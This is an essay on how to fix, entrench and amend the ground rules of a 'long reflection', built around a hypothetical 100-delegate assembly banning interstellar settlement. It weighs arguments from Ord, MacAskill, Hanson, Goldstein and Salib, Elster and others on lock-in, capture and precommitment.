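# Fixing and Amending the Ground Rules of a Long Reflection

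## What a long reflection is and why its rules are hard to fix

A long reflection is a proposed period, stable and safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what it values before taking any irreversible step. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, Ord made it part of a long-term strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill returned to it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The main example in both books is the settlement of other stars, since settlers would carry their moral mistakes to places from which nobody could recall them.

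A long reflection needs procedural ground rules that cover what people may not do in the meantime, who takes part, how the participants decide, how they change the rules and how they end the period. Writing these rules is awkward because people would begin a long reflection suspecting that their own moral judgment is poor, yet they would have to rely on that judgment to write the rules on the first day.

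### Safety first, then thought, then action

Ord's strategy has three stages. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He therefore wants humanity to first reach "existential security", a state in which that risk is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next. Humanity acts on its conclusions only after the reflection ends, and then sees its potential "fully realized", as described in *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

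The case for waiting is that people today probably hold some moral view that their descendants will find as appalling as we find slavery. In an early interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still thought slavery justified. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in support of the idea, argues that if humanity had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, it might have taken slavery with it.

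Ord would hold back less than the name suggests. In *The Precipice* he writes that life and progress in most areas would carry on, and he compares the period to the Renaissance, when some intellectual projects ran for centuries. People could act boldly before they finished the thinking, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each irreversible step. Ord restated this in 2026 in the discussion under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), which had proposed a rival name and a gloomier version of the idea. He complained that some critics attack a straw man in which all new technology has to wait, whereas he would delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy. Critics can fairly reply that later people may not read the proposal so narrowly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* takes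 harsh limits on economic growth to be a natural interpretation, one that future generations might choose if nobody pushed back, and warns that deliberation cut off from practical necessity would lose touch with reality.

Estimates of how long a long reflection should take vary widely. In January 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. By September of that year, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he was saying "a million years or something". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote of tens of thousands of years. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" in his book; in 2026 he said thousands of years would be ideal and gave millions as an upper bound, the point at which waiting would start to lose humanity an appreciable fraction of everything it could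 ever reach. That bound comes from a calculation, while the other figures are closer to illustrations of how little almost any delay would matter against a future of billions of years.

MacAskill no longer assumes that the reflection must be long. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to very advanced AI, he writes that superintelligence could supply so much thinking that the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". He now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a wider concept that means an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future. *For A Deep Reflection* goes further and expects that AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. How much time this saves depends on who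 does the judging. In 2018 MacAskill wanted machines to supply arguments and people to decide what is right, or at most to hand over the deciding gradually. He called it reckless to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it. If people still have to be persuaded, the reflection can go no faster than they change their minds, however quickly the arguments arrive.

Uncertainty about how long the reflection will last also makes its rules harder to write. A clause that lets each generation reconsider the rules makes sense if the reflection lasts ten thousand years, but does nothing if it ends after five years.

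### An assembly of 100 delegates

Ord doubts that a long reflection should have a formal structure. He points out that humanity made its moral progress of the last three thousand years without one, and that trying to formalise the process could raise the chance of getting stuck. MacAskill said in 2018 that how to set up a long reflection was a "super important" question on which he would love to see far more work, though he thought it very unlikely that one would happen. Ord's doubt is convincing about the thinking but less so about the waiting, because a long reflection, unlike past moral progress, requires stopping people from leaving the solar system, which takes at least one rule and someone to enforce it.

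Suppose an assembly of 100 delegates, with one vote each, governs a long reflection. The delegates enforce a ban on settling other star systems, hold open debates about what humanity should eventually do, and vote on amendments, which are changes to the ground rules, including the ban.

The ban is meant to prevent lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, defines an important feature of humanity's long-run future as locked in at a given moment if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Extinction qualifies, and so does the case the delegates' ban is meant to prevent, in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

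Ord instead defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this wording because one then has to say for whom the change is impossible. To see why that matters, suppose that any 51 delegates in the assembly may repeal the ban, but every school on Earth teaches children to regard it as sacred. In one sense the delegates could repeal it tomorrow. The definition by probabilities gives a clearer answer. The ban is locked in, because an extremely well-informed observer would give its repeal almost no chance. The drawback of this definition, which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, is that it puts a rash decision in the same class as the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument. A successful long reflection would also end in lock-in, so its designer can only aim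 to keep lock-in from happening before the thinking is done.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary decisions, usually by requiring more votes and sometimes by requiring a delay or a second vote. Capture happens when a faction gains enough control over the rules, or over whoever guards them, to use them for its own ends.

### Two ways for the rules to fail

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few "endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In the assembly, this would mean that a vote could end the ban, but bribes, riots or a secret launch could not. This is attractive, but it would still let people with bad intentions vote.

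A faction could change good rules. For example, delegates whose group has already built its ships might gather enough votes to exempt those ships from the ban, and in the same session cut the debates short so that nobody can argue against the exemption. Well-meaning people could also be unable to change a bad rule. The founders, in a hurry, might ban every craft that leaves the solar system, and delegates in another century might discover that the wording also forbids unmanned probes that could warn Earth of danger. Most of them would want to correct it, but they might not find the votes an amendment needs.

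Letting the ships depart is often a worse mistake than a clumsy ban, because the departure is final and the ban only causes delay. But a bad rule can also be fatal if it blocks the answer to a new threat, and it can be permanent. Bad regimes of the past tended to end anyway, through invasion, a botched succession or revolt, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AI could prevent such endings. A designer who always errs on the side of strictness is relying on events outside the rules to end a bad rule, and those events may no longer happen.

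Guarding against either failure tends to make the other more likely, because a vote count shows how many delegates want a change but not why. If 55 delegates back the exemption for the ships and, a century later, 55 back the correction for the probes, any voting threshold that defeats the first also defeats the second. A stricter threshold helps only to the extent that good amendments attract more support than bad ones. Open debate gives some reason to hope that they will, but doesn't guarantee it.

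Strict amendment rules can also help a faction capture the process. The more votes an amendment needs, the fewer delegates it takes to block one, so a small group that benefits from a flawed rule can keep it in place. Strict rules also protect whatever is in the text at the time, so a faction that wins enough votes once, in a year of panic, can pass amendments that are just as hard to repeal.

Reducing one of the two dangers does not increase the other by exactly the same amount, though, and most of what a designer can do is choose rules that hinder a faction more than they hinder reformers. Delay is the clearest example, because the wording about probes will be just as wrong in ten years, while the shipowners may have lost their majority. Even so, a faction can wait out a delay, and a delay can hold up changes needed in a real emergency.

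Dai worries that a long reflection could go wrong without any faction capturing it, because people as they are now are bad at philosophy, overrate their own competence and are easy to manipulate. In the early stages the process might drift somewhere bad that it could not leave, or people might end it too soon out of collective overconfidence. For the rule-writer this looks much like capture, except that every delegate means well. Ord replies that he would expect such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. This disagreement matters a good deal to how strict the rules should be. Loose rules will do if traps develop slowly, since the delegates can correct their course, but fast traps require barriers set up in advance. Ord's confidence is also more plausible for a reflection that lasts thousands of years than for one that machine thinking compresses into a few.

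### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a society that wants its values to stay open has to fix a few of its institutions and ideas in place, because otherwise a "more thorough-going lock-in" will follow. He calls this the lock-in paradox, and *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022) quotes the passage at length. Cultures that are good at entrenching themselves tend to spread, and a society may outgrow its neighbours or have more children without being morally better. If nobody interferes, this competition determines the future, and the ideologies with the most military power and the will to crush rivals suppress the rest, so doing nothing also leads to lock-in. MacAskill's candidates for what to fix include certain forms of free speech and international norms, modelled on antitrust law, that would stop any single country from becoming too populous. In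 the assembly, the ban on settlement and the open debates serve this purpose.

Ord had reached nearly the same conclusion in an endnote to *The Precipice*. If the guiding principle is to keep options open, he wrote, one might conclude that the only thing to lock in is the minimisation of lock-in. He called this elegant but suggested a softer version. Some options would close off all the others, the most extreme being humanity's deliberate extinction. Rather than forbid that choice for ever, people could delay their ability to make it or require a large supermajority. This would guard against accidental extinction while allowing for the unlikely event that later generations find a good reason for it. His model is a constitution, which is very hard but not impossible to overturn. Ord's "very hard" and MacAskill's "lock in" may differ less than they seem to, however. Under the definition in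 *AGI and Lock-in*, a hurdle that no majority will ever clear locks a rule in just as firmly as an outright ban on changing it.

Hanson, an economist, accepts that values might stop changing but objects to MacAskill's measures for preventing it. He says this could happen if one power took over and imposed its values everywhere, or if decentralised competition gradually selected the fittest values. He argues that MacAskill's measures against competition require central powers strong enough to limit nations and slow change, and that such powers could themselves stop values from changing by imposing their own. He guesses that values would converge a lot faster under such regulation than under open competition, and says that MacAskill does not consider this risk. He grants that more deliberation probably would not hurt.

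This does not resolve the paradox, since Hanson also expects competition to produce convergence in the long run. The dispute is over which danger is larger and sooner, and there is no precedent for either on this scale to settle it. The answer depends heavily on how likely a sudden AI-driven takeover is. Hanson thinks it improbable, and anyone who agrees has less need of a strong regulator. His point does apply to the assembly. To enforce its ban, the delegates must be able to stop any ship that anyone builds, and a body with that much power is worth capturing. The EA Forum's entry reports a related criticism, which it credits to Hanson and Felix Stocker, that eliminating nearly all existential risk would already require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, the subjects the reflection was supposed to consider. Founding the assembly would be one of those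 decisions about global governance.

One way to reduce the problem is to lock in a procedure and leave the values open. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* argues for this on the ground that gains without such protection will probably be reversed over the very long run. A procedure commits people to less than a creed would, but it is not neutral. A commenter in the discussion of Dai's proposal observes that slight variants of the same reflection process can end in fierce disagreement, because what people learn first frames what they learn later. Delegates who hear a century of economists and then a century of priests may reach a different conclusion from delegates who hear them in the reverse order, even though the rule that set the order would have seemed purely administrative.

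## Deciding whether to have common rules and what they should cover

The founders of the assembly could settle hundreds of matters in advance, such as the order of speakers, or leave them alone. They could also write no common rules and let countries, companies and churches carry on as they do now. MacAskill's idea of viatopia is a useful starting point because he tries to say what a society needs in the meantime without saying where it should end up.

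### Viatopia and its conditions

Viatopia means, roughly, "by way of this place". In his Forethought essay on the idea, MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. He contrasts viatopia with two other approaches to the future. Utopians choose an ideal final society and steer towards it. Writers have proposed such societies since Plato, and many of them look dystopian to us now, so MacAskill expects that ours would look abhorrent to our descendants. Piecemeal reformers choose no destination and fix the most urgent problem, then the next one. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but he thinks it fails when many enormous problems arrive at once and somebody has to rank them. For example, looking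 only for the most urgent problem doesn't help a reformer decide whether to speed up AI, and cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for coordination.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes "societal primary goods", a phrase he adapts from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society benefits from abundance, scientific knowledge, trade, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war, whatever future its members prefer. The rest of the list concerns steering. People in a viatopia keep a wide range of futures possible and are able and motivated to reflect on their values. They arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help them get what they value. Their arrangements are also stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A piecemeal reformer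 would want nearly all of this too, so the two approaches differ more over whether to keep such a list in mind than over what to do.

MacAskill quantifies the definition in a footnote. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one that a highly intelligent, well-informed observer today would place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60 and qualifies. A society certain to reach a pleasant future worth 40 does not. MacAskill uses "outcome" to mean a society's whole history, so anyone who thinks a coup spoils whatever good follows from it can count the coup against the total. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the society with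 a 40% risk of extinction would fail his own condition about catastrophe, so his list of conditions is more useful to a rule-writer than the numerical definition.

Two conditions on the list conflict. To keep every option open, the delegates should let a later majority abolish the assembly, but to have arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, they should prevent that. Each arrangement they protect rules out futures in which people live under a different one.

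MacAskill's solution is to lock in only a procedure. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compared this to the US Constitutional Convention, whose members fixed a way of deliberating that left room for experiment. The lock-in paradox leads him to a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future*, where he urges us to push towards values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). The blogger thinks that MacAskill pays too little attention to conscience. A delegate from a strict religious order might well agree, since such a person would see moral exploration as a doctrine in itself.

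The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* argues that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, which future generations may regret, but it still considers openness the most prudent way to respect those generations' autonomy. That seems right as long as people who regret openness can reverse it. People who dislike an open society can close it by persuading a majority, while people born into a closed one may be unable to open it. But if the founders make the open structures very hard to overturn, even a large majority cannot close them, and much of this advantage disappears. The founders can limit this problem by protecting few structures, so they need to know which rules are necessary at the start and which can wait.

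### Reasons to write rules early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse consider a period in which AI takes over research and drives a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human deliberation does not speed up to match. They compare this to the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving on schedule while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

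MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some preparations, such as an agreement to share power, have to come before the intelligence explosion. This is probably because rivals will promise to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner will have little reason to promise anything afterwards.

They also expect technology that would make promises far more binding. Two nations could program their automated armies to obey a treaty and let each other verify the programming, or a third party's "treaty bots" could enforce it. This would do much to solve the assembly's enforcement problem, since no delegate could quietly let a ship through. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could run indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. If the founders built their careless ban on every craft leaving the solar system into such machines, even a unanimous assembly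 might be unable to change it to let probes leave.

A world government might arise in the same years, either because one country becomes much more powerful than all the others combined or because the major powers agree to manage the explosion together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think its constitution could last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no rival states and AI could help maintain the constitution. Without other countries' examples to expose it, a drafting error might last as long as the constitution.

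Common rules about space would need to be agreed early. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build a large industry away from Earth could come to dominate the others without attacking anybody. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to step in early enough if exclusive claims clearly broke international law. The first missions to other stars would not need to carry living people, only the information and machinery to start a civilisation. Star systems also appear to be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first would keep what they took. A ban on settlement would therefore have to pass before the first mission left.

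Nobody can test the claim about defence yet, and it matters a lot because the first allocation would not be final if attackers could take a star system from its first owner. The argument still supports early rules if the claim has only a moderate chance of being true, since waiting a few decades is a small loss compared with a permanent mistake. Early rules can also be temporary. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines a global convention that lasts one month and might adopt a constitution for a single year.

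### The objection that a long reflection needs a world government

Hanson argued against the long reflection itself in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He observes that many small choices correlate across people and over time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that people could reverse them only at enormous cost. Cars are an example, since no country voted on rebuilding its cities around them. Such change is common, and preventing it for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson says this coordination would deserve the name "world government". He also thinks that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and that a small group could then veto any proposal to end it.

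Ord discusses world government in a passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes. Ord distrusts a world with a single point of control because it might raise existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could reach security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop actors in one or two countries from jeopardising everybody's future.

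Hanson and Ord disagree mainly because they mean different things by "irreversible". Hanson counts any change that would be very hard to undo, and banning all such changes would indeed forbid most of ordinary life. A defender of the long reflection can restrict the ban to changes that nobody could undo, however hard they tried. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, as Hanson might reply, but some changes are far harder to undo than others. A country could remove cars from its cities in a few decades if it wanted to badly enough. But if a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and the delegates changed their minds a century later, their radio message would take nearly ten thousand years to catch up with it. Hanson concedes that it might be possible to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times", which is close to the narrow version Ord now defends, except in how long it would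 last.

But even a narrow ban needs enforcement, and how intrusive that must be depends on what the enforcers are looking for. At 99% of the speed of light, a one-kilogram probe carries about as much energy as the whole world now uses in eight hours, so it would be difficult to launch one secretly at that speed. Slower probes need far less energy. A ban on building superintelligence is harder to enforce, because the enforcers have to watch research as well as launch sites. So Hanson's objection fails against a ban on fast interstellar launches but still largely applies to a ban on AI research, which Ord also counts among the radical choices to delay.

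Hanson and Stocker also argue that safety itself requires irreversible decisions. If so, humanity could not finish becoming safe before it starts to reflect, as Ord proposes. The EA Forum's entry adds that trade-offs between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open are everywhere, so it may make no sense to speak of two distinct stages with one taking precedence. Stocker also doubts that people could reach safety without a global government or hegemon, and without authoritarian institutions that stop groups from pursuing their own interests. In the assembly's case, somebody has to decide before the first session who controls the existing nuclear weapons, who may run the most advanced AI and what the inspectors may search. Those decisions strongly influence who will hold power while the delegates debate.

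This is a good objection to a strict sequence of stages, and Ord does not seem wholly committed to one, since he describes the first two stages together as something like "designing a constitution for humanity". It is a weaker objection to delay, because an inspection regime closes off some futures, but far fewer than a fleet of colony ships does, and the delegates can still postpone the larger decision after making the smaller one. The objection should change what the rulebook contains. It should include the inspectors' powers, so that the amendment rule applies to them. If the founders treat the safety measures as already settled and leave them out of the rules, later delegates will have no procedure for revising some of the most consequential choices of the whole period.

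### Markets and democracy as the alternative

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib doubt that humanity needs new institutions for any of this. They argue that markets under democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best way to manage even the far future. They compare people who worry about lock-in to Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis but, in their view, missed how liberal societies would respond, for instance by creating the welfare state.

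Much of Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy rests on error correction. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, which they can do without knowing which policy is best. Losers accept the result because they expect to win some other time, and no policy is final. A democracy also has procedures for changing its own institutions, including constitutional amendment. Goldstein and Salib think this argument gets stronger in the far future, because people will be less certain about policy and bad rulers could last longer.

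They make a similar argument about lock-in itself. *AGI and Lock-in* supposes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, but they point out that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are all meant to prevent one. They add that lock-in of values might matter less than others fear, since markets serve people's preferences even when people are selfish. They acknowledge that this depends on measuring welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. Lock-in would be more worrying on a theory in which some goods matter whether or not anybody wants them. A long reflection is meant to find out which theory is true, so its defenders can hardly assume at the start the one that makes lock-in less worrying.

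Goldstein and Salib call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism, meaning proposals that sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. In their example against viatopia, a small group with good morals could attempt a coup with a 20% chance of success, which would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. Liberal institutions would certainly produce a society worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, yet it offers the only chance of a viatopia in MacAskill's sense, and they are not certain which course he would recommend. This is a good objection to maximising the chance of reaching viatopia. But MacAskill's definition only specifies which societies count as viatopias, and someone can accept it while still choosing the course with the higher expected value. Since he does urge decisions that "move us towards viatopia", he could usefully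 clarify whether he means maximising the chance of viatopia or maximising expected value.

Goldstein and Salib's argument against the long reflection is about economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, which changes society radically. People who wanted to spend 200 years preparing for such change would first have to block it. If the reflection is instead compatible with growth, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure what its supporters want to add. They also consider a superintelligent AI that does the whole reflection in an hour. Society must then either obey its verdict, which is illiberal, or let it argue its case like anyone else, and it might persuade few people.

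Ord's narrow version largely escapes the dilemma, because its supporters want to add only a few specific prohibitions, and ordinary life would go on growing and changing. Goldstein and Salib would resist the prohibition on settlement too. They favour clear property rights over medium-sized parts of space, even if allocated first come, first served, because common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well and very small shares are costly to combine. They argue that trade would then move resources to those who can use them best, and that a government could break up any owner who grew too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But the US government was much stronger than Standard Oil. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe, no authority could break up the holdings of someone who owned a distant one.

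The error-correction argument has the same gap. Voters cannot bring back the ships by removing the delegates who let them go. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that trial and error does not work for existential risks, since nobody survives the error to learn from it. Faster technological change makes this worse, because at ten times the current pace, a government with a four-year term would preside over forty years' worth of change between elections. On Forethought's podcast, Goldstein and Salib also discussed why very advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers no longer needs a coalition of human supporters. A dominant institution could arise this way, and its rise would weaken the safeguards Goldstein and Salib rely on when people most needed them.

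Goldstein and Salib also accept that some rules need protection. AIs are cheap to copy, so if each had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. To prevent this, they suggest denying the vote to AIs that simply do their owners' bidding, capping AIs' share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce, and they expect that many of these rules would need to be entrenched. Their disagreement with MacAskill is therefore about how many rules to protect and on which subjects. Their strongest point is that every new institution has to outperform an existing one that people have tested for a long time.

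### Thin and thick rulebooks

The smallest set of common rules in this literature comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book describes a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue different visions of the good life, everybody is free to leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. MacAskill mentions it as a possible viatopia, alongside his own "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices would let the best societies win out over time, and the blogger Scott Alexander's similar "Archipelago". Such a framework has no common debate or assembly, so a faction has no central body to capture.

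Somebody has to enforce the right to leave, so a faction could still capture the framework by becoming the strongest community. Where people choose to move is also a poor guide to which communities are best. As *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out, a society that extorts resources from its neighbours may be a pleasant place to live. A society that raises no children may look superior because it attracts migrants from one that does, although it could not exist without the other. A worse problem for a long reflection is that a community intent on settling the galaxy could take most of the reachable stars while its neighbours were still experimenting, without stopping anybody from leaving or imposing its way of life on any other community.

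A thin rulebook deals with that case. In the assembly, it would contain a ban on irreversible acts, an amendment rule for how delegates may change the text, and an exit rule for who may declare the reflection finished and on what test. This is close to Ord's bare minimum. Compared with a long text, it gives the founders fewer chances to make a mistake and the enforcers less power to abuse, and rival countries could probably agree to it sooner.

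A thin rulebook is weak where the founders leave something out, such as who may be a delegate. Suppose there are 100 delegates, amendments need two thirds of the votes, and 55 delegates want to exempt their own ships from the ban. They are 12 votes short. But if a simple majority can admit new members, the 55 can seat 35 friends and pass the exemption with 90 votes out of 135. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same danger in giving one vote to each copy of an AI, since most of the power would go to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. An amendment rule depends on who can vote, so even a thin rulebook has to protect the list of voters.

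The founders have also said nothing about debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could give anyone the equivalent of an army of the most skilled lobbyists and marketers. Delegates with that help could win two thirds of the votes without breaking a rule. Vague wording is also a risk, because if the rules ban only "irreversible acts", whoever interprets the ban can choose Hanson's meaning and use a short rulebook to control almost everything. MacAskill warns in his Forethought post that control can also grow gradually. Leaders who can entrench themselves for 10 years may use the time to secure another 20, and then 40. In the same way, a minimal set of norms that the whole world accepts could lead to much deeper lock-in.

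A thick rulebook also regulates debate and participation. MacAskill's suggestions in *What We Owe the Future* go some way towards one. He would protect free speech, limit the population of any single country, allow fairly free migration so that people's moves give evidence about which societies are better, and discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* criticizes these rules in detail. The United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, so a population limit might force them to stop immigration at once, and migration would then no longer provide the evidence MacAskill wants. People might rush to enter a country before it reached its limit. Enforcing a limit against births could lead to atrocities. The comparison of the limit with antitrust law also fails, because that law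 generally forbids unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, not monopoly itself.

The same critic doubts that a rule against lying would do much good. In universities, the critic argues, explicit lies do less harm than people who rerun an analysis until they get the approved answer, or who avoid a line of research because colleagues would punish them for it. A rule strong enough to stop that would need officials to judge whether people are reasoning honestly. A faction that controlled those officials could silence its opponents in the name of good debate, and gaining that control would take far fewer people than winning two thirds of an assembly. Thick rules therefore protect delegates from manipulation only as long as the officials are honest.

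Some rules about debate take very little judgment to apply. The founders could require that every amendment appear in full a year before the vote, or that any ten delegates may demand a day of debate on it. A clerk can check both by counting, so a faction gains little by controlling the clerk. Such rules would not stop skilled persuasion, but they would give opponents time to answer it. A thin rulebook with a few such rules and a protected list of voters is harder to capture than either a bare rulebook or one that tries to police honesty.

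The list of voters is the hardest part to write, because counting can't settle whether AIs should have seats or who should speak for people not yet born. MacAskill treats the division of power among humans, AIs and future generations as an open question about viatopia. The founders have to give some answer before the first session, when there are no delegates to vote.

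## Choosing which rules to put beyond ordinary change

The founders of the assembly now have a thin rulebook, a few rules about debate and some powers for inspectors. Making rules hard to change protects bad ones as well as good ones, so the founders have to decide which rules deserve that protection. To do so, they need to work out what protection is good for.

### The case for tying one's own hands

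In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs for release. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person precommits by making a decision now that changes something in the outside world and so makes a later decision more likely. A smoker can precommit by throwing away his cigarettes, but not by merely resolving to be strong.

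Elster's *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks* (1994) gives two reasons why a society might put some rules beyond ordinary change. People might foresee that sudden panics, fears or hopes will override their considered judgment, or that they will have a reason to abandon a good plan once others have acted on it. Elster illustrates the second reason with inflation. A government that promises stable prices will be tempted to let them rise a little once employers and workers have fixed wages, because lower real wages create jobs. Workers expect this and ask for more from the start, so they end up with the real wage they would have had anyway, plus inflation.

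The assembly has the same problem with ships. The delegates can announce that they will never license a ship built in defiance of the ban. But once a country has fifty of them fuelled and crewed, licensing them looks better than going to war, and the shipbuilders know this before they start. So even delegates who never panic would have a reason to limit their own power to grant licences.

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes went further and denied that binding rules are mainly a restriction. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. His answer, as the philosopher János Kis summarizes it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), is that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and they will never reach a decision if they reopen the procedure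 every time. Holmes compares constitutions to the rules of grammar, which limit what a speaker can say but also make it possible to say anything at all.

This is right, but it doesn't explain why delegates should protect a rule that forbids something, such as the ban on settlement. It explains why a hundred delegates need a settled way of voting, as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, though many different ways would do. A remark in Holmes's later essay *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012) fits the ban better. Holmes says that a government can borrow more cheaply if it credibly commits itself to repaying its debts. Ancient Athens, whose citizens changed their laws so readily that allies found the city hard to rely on, made some decrees irrevocable for much the same reason. If rival countries believe that the ban will still be in force in thirty years, none of them has to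 start building ships as insurance.

### Whose hands the founders tie

Elster later gave up much of the analogy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argues that a person has one part that plans and another that gives in to temptation, but that society has "neither an ego nor an id", so no group has a natural claim to be the part that plans. He had already quoted, in 1994, the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that people in politics only ever try to bind others. For example, the American constitution forbids the states to print paper money, which Elster sees as a minority elite protecting itself against the majority.

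There are ancient stories of both kinds of binding. Herodotus writes that the Athenians swore solemn oaths to live for ten years under whatever laws Solon gave them, and that Solon then went abroad for ten years so that nobody could make him repeal any. Plutarch, writing more than five centuries later, says the laws were to last a hundred years. He also gives a more everyday reason for the trip: people kept coming to Solon's door with suggested additions and cuts. In Plutarch's life of Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's institutions, the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he returns from consulting the oracle at Delphi. The oracle approves the laws, and Lycurgus sends the answer home and starves himself to death so that the oath never ends. Herodotus doesn't have this story, and Plutarch admits that everything about Lycurgus is in dispute.

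In Herodotus's version, the Athenians bound themselves for a fixed term. The Spartans agreed to keep their laws only until Lycurgus came home, and he made the promise permanent by never returning. Neither city's laws did quite what their lawgiver hoped. Plutarch claims that Sparta's kings changed nothing for five hundred years, yet he also dates the first ephors, the magistrates who came to hold the kings in check, to about 130 years after Lycurgus. In Athens, some thirty years after Solon's reforms, the citizens voted Peisistratus a bodyguard. He used it to seize the Acropolis and rule as a tyrant, while leaving most of Solon's laws in force. The assembly should worry more about the Athenian case, since a faction that controls the delegates may not need to amend anything.

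A long reflection also reverses the Ulysses story. Ulysses binds himself because he knows better on the open sea than he will within earshot of the Sirens, whereas the founders of a reflection want one because they expect later delegates to know better than they do. Elster makes a related point about "standing passions", such as religious or ethnic prejudice. Founders who share a prejudice have no motive to guard against it, so precommitment can protect people from a sudden panic but not from a moral mistake that everybody made at the start. The analogy still supports a fairly narrow case for precommitment. Later delegates could be wiser on the whole and still panic in a particular month, and rivals will still need promises that they can rely on.

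The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is sceptical even of this. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he points out that a democracy, unlike Ulysses, consists of many people who disagree in good faith. The crew can ignore Ulysses because he told them in advance that he would be out of his mind. If 60 delegates vote to lift the ban and 40 vote to keep it, nobody is out of their mind, and the founders' opinion is just one more opinion, held by people who voted earlier. As Kis reports, Waldron accepts that hysteria happens but says it passes quickly, so a compulsory delay would deal with it without restricting majority rule. He also thinks it presumptuous to assume that majorities will crush minorities, and would rather assume that citizens argue about justice and the common good.

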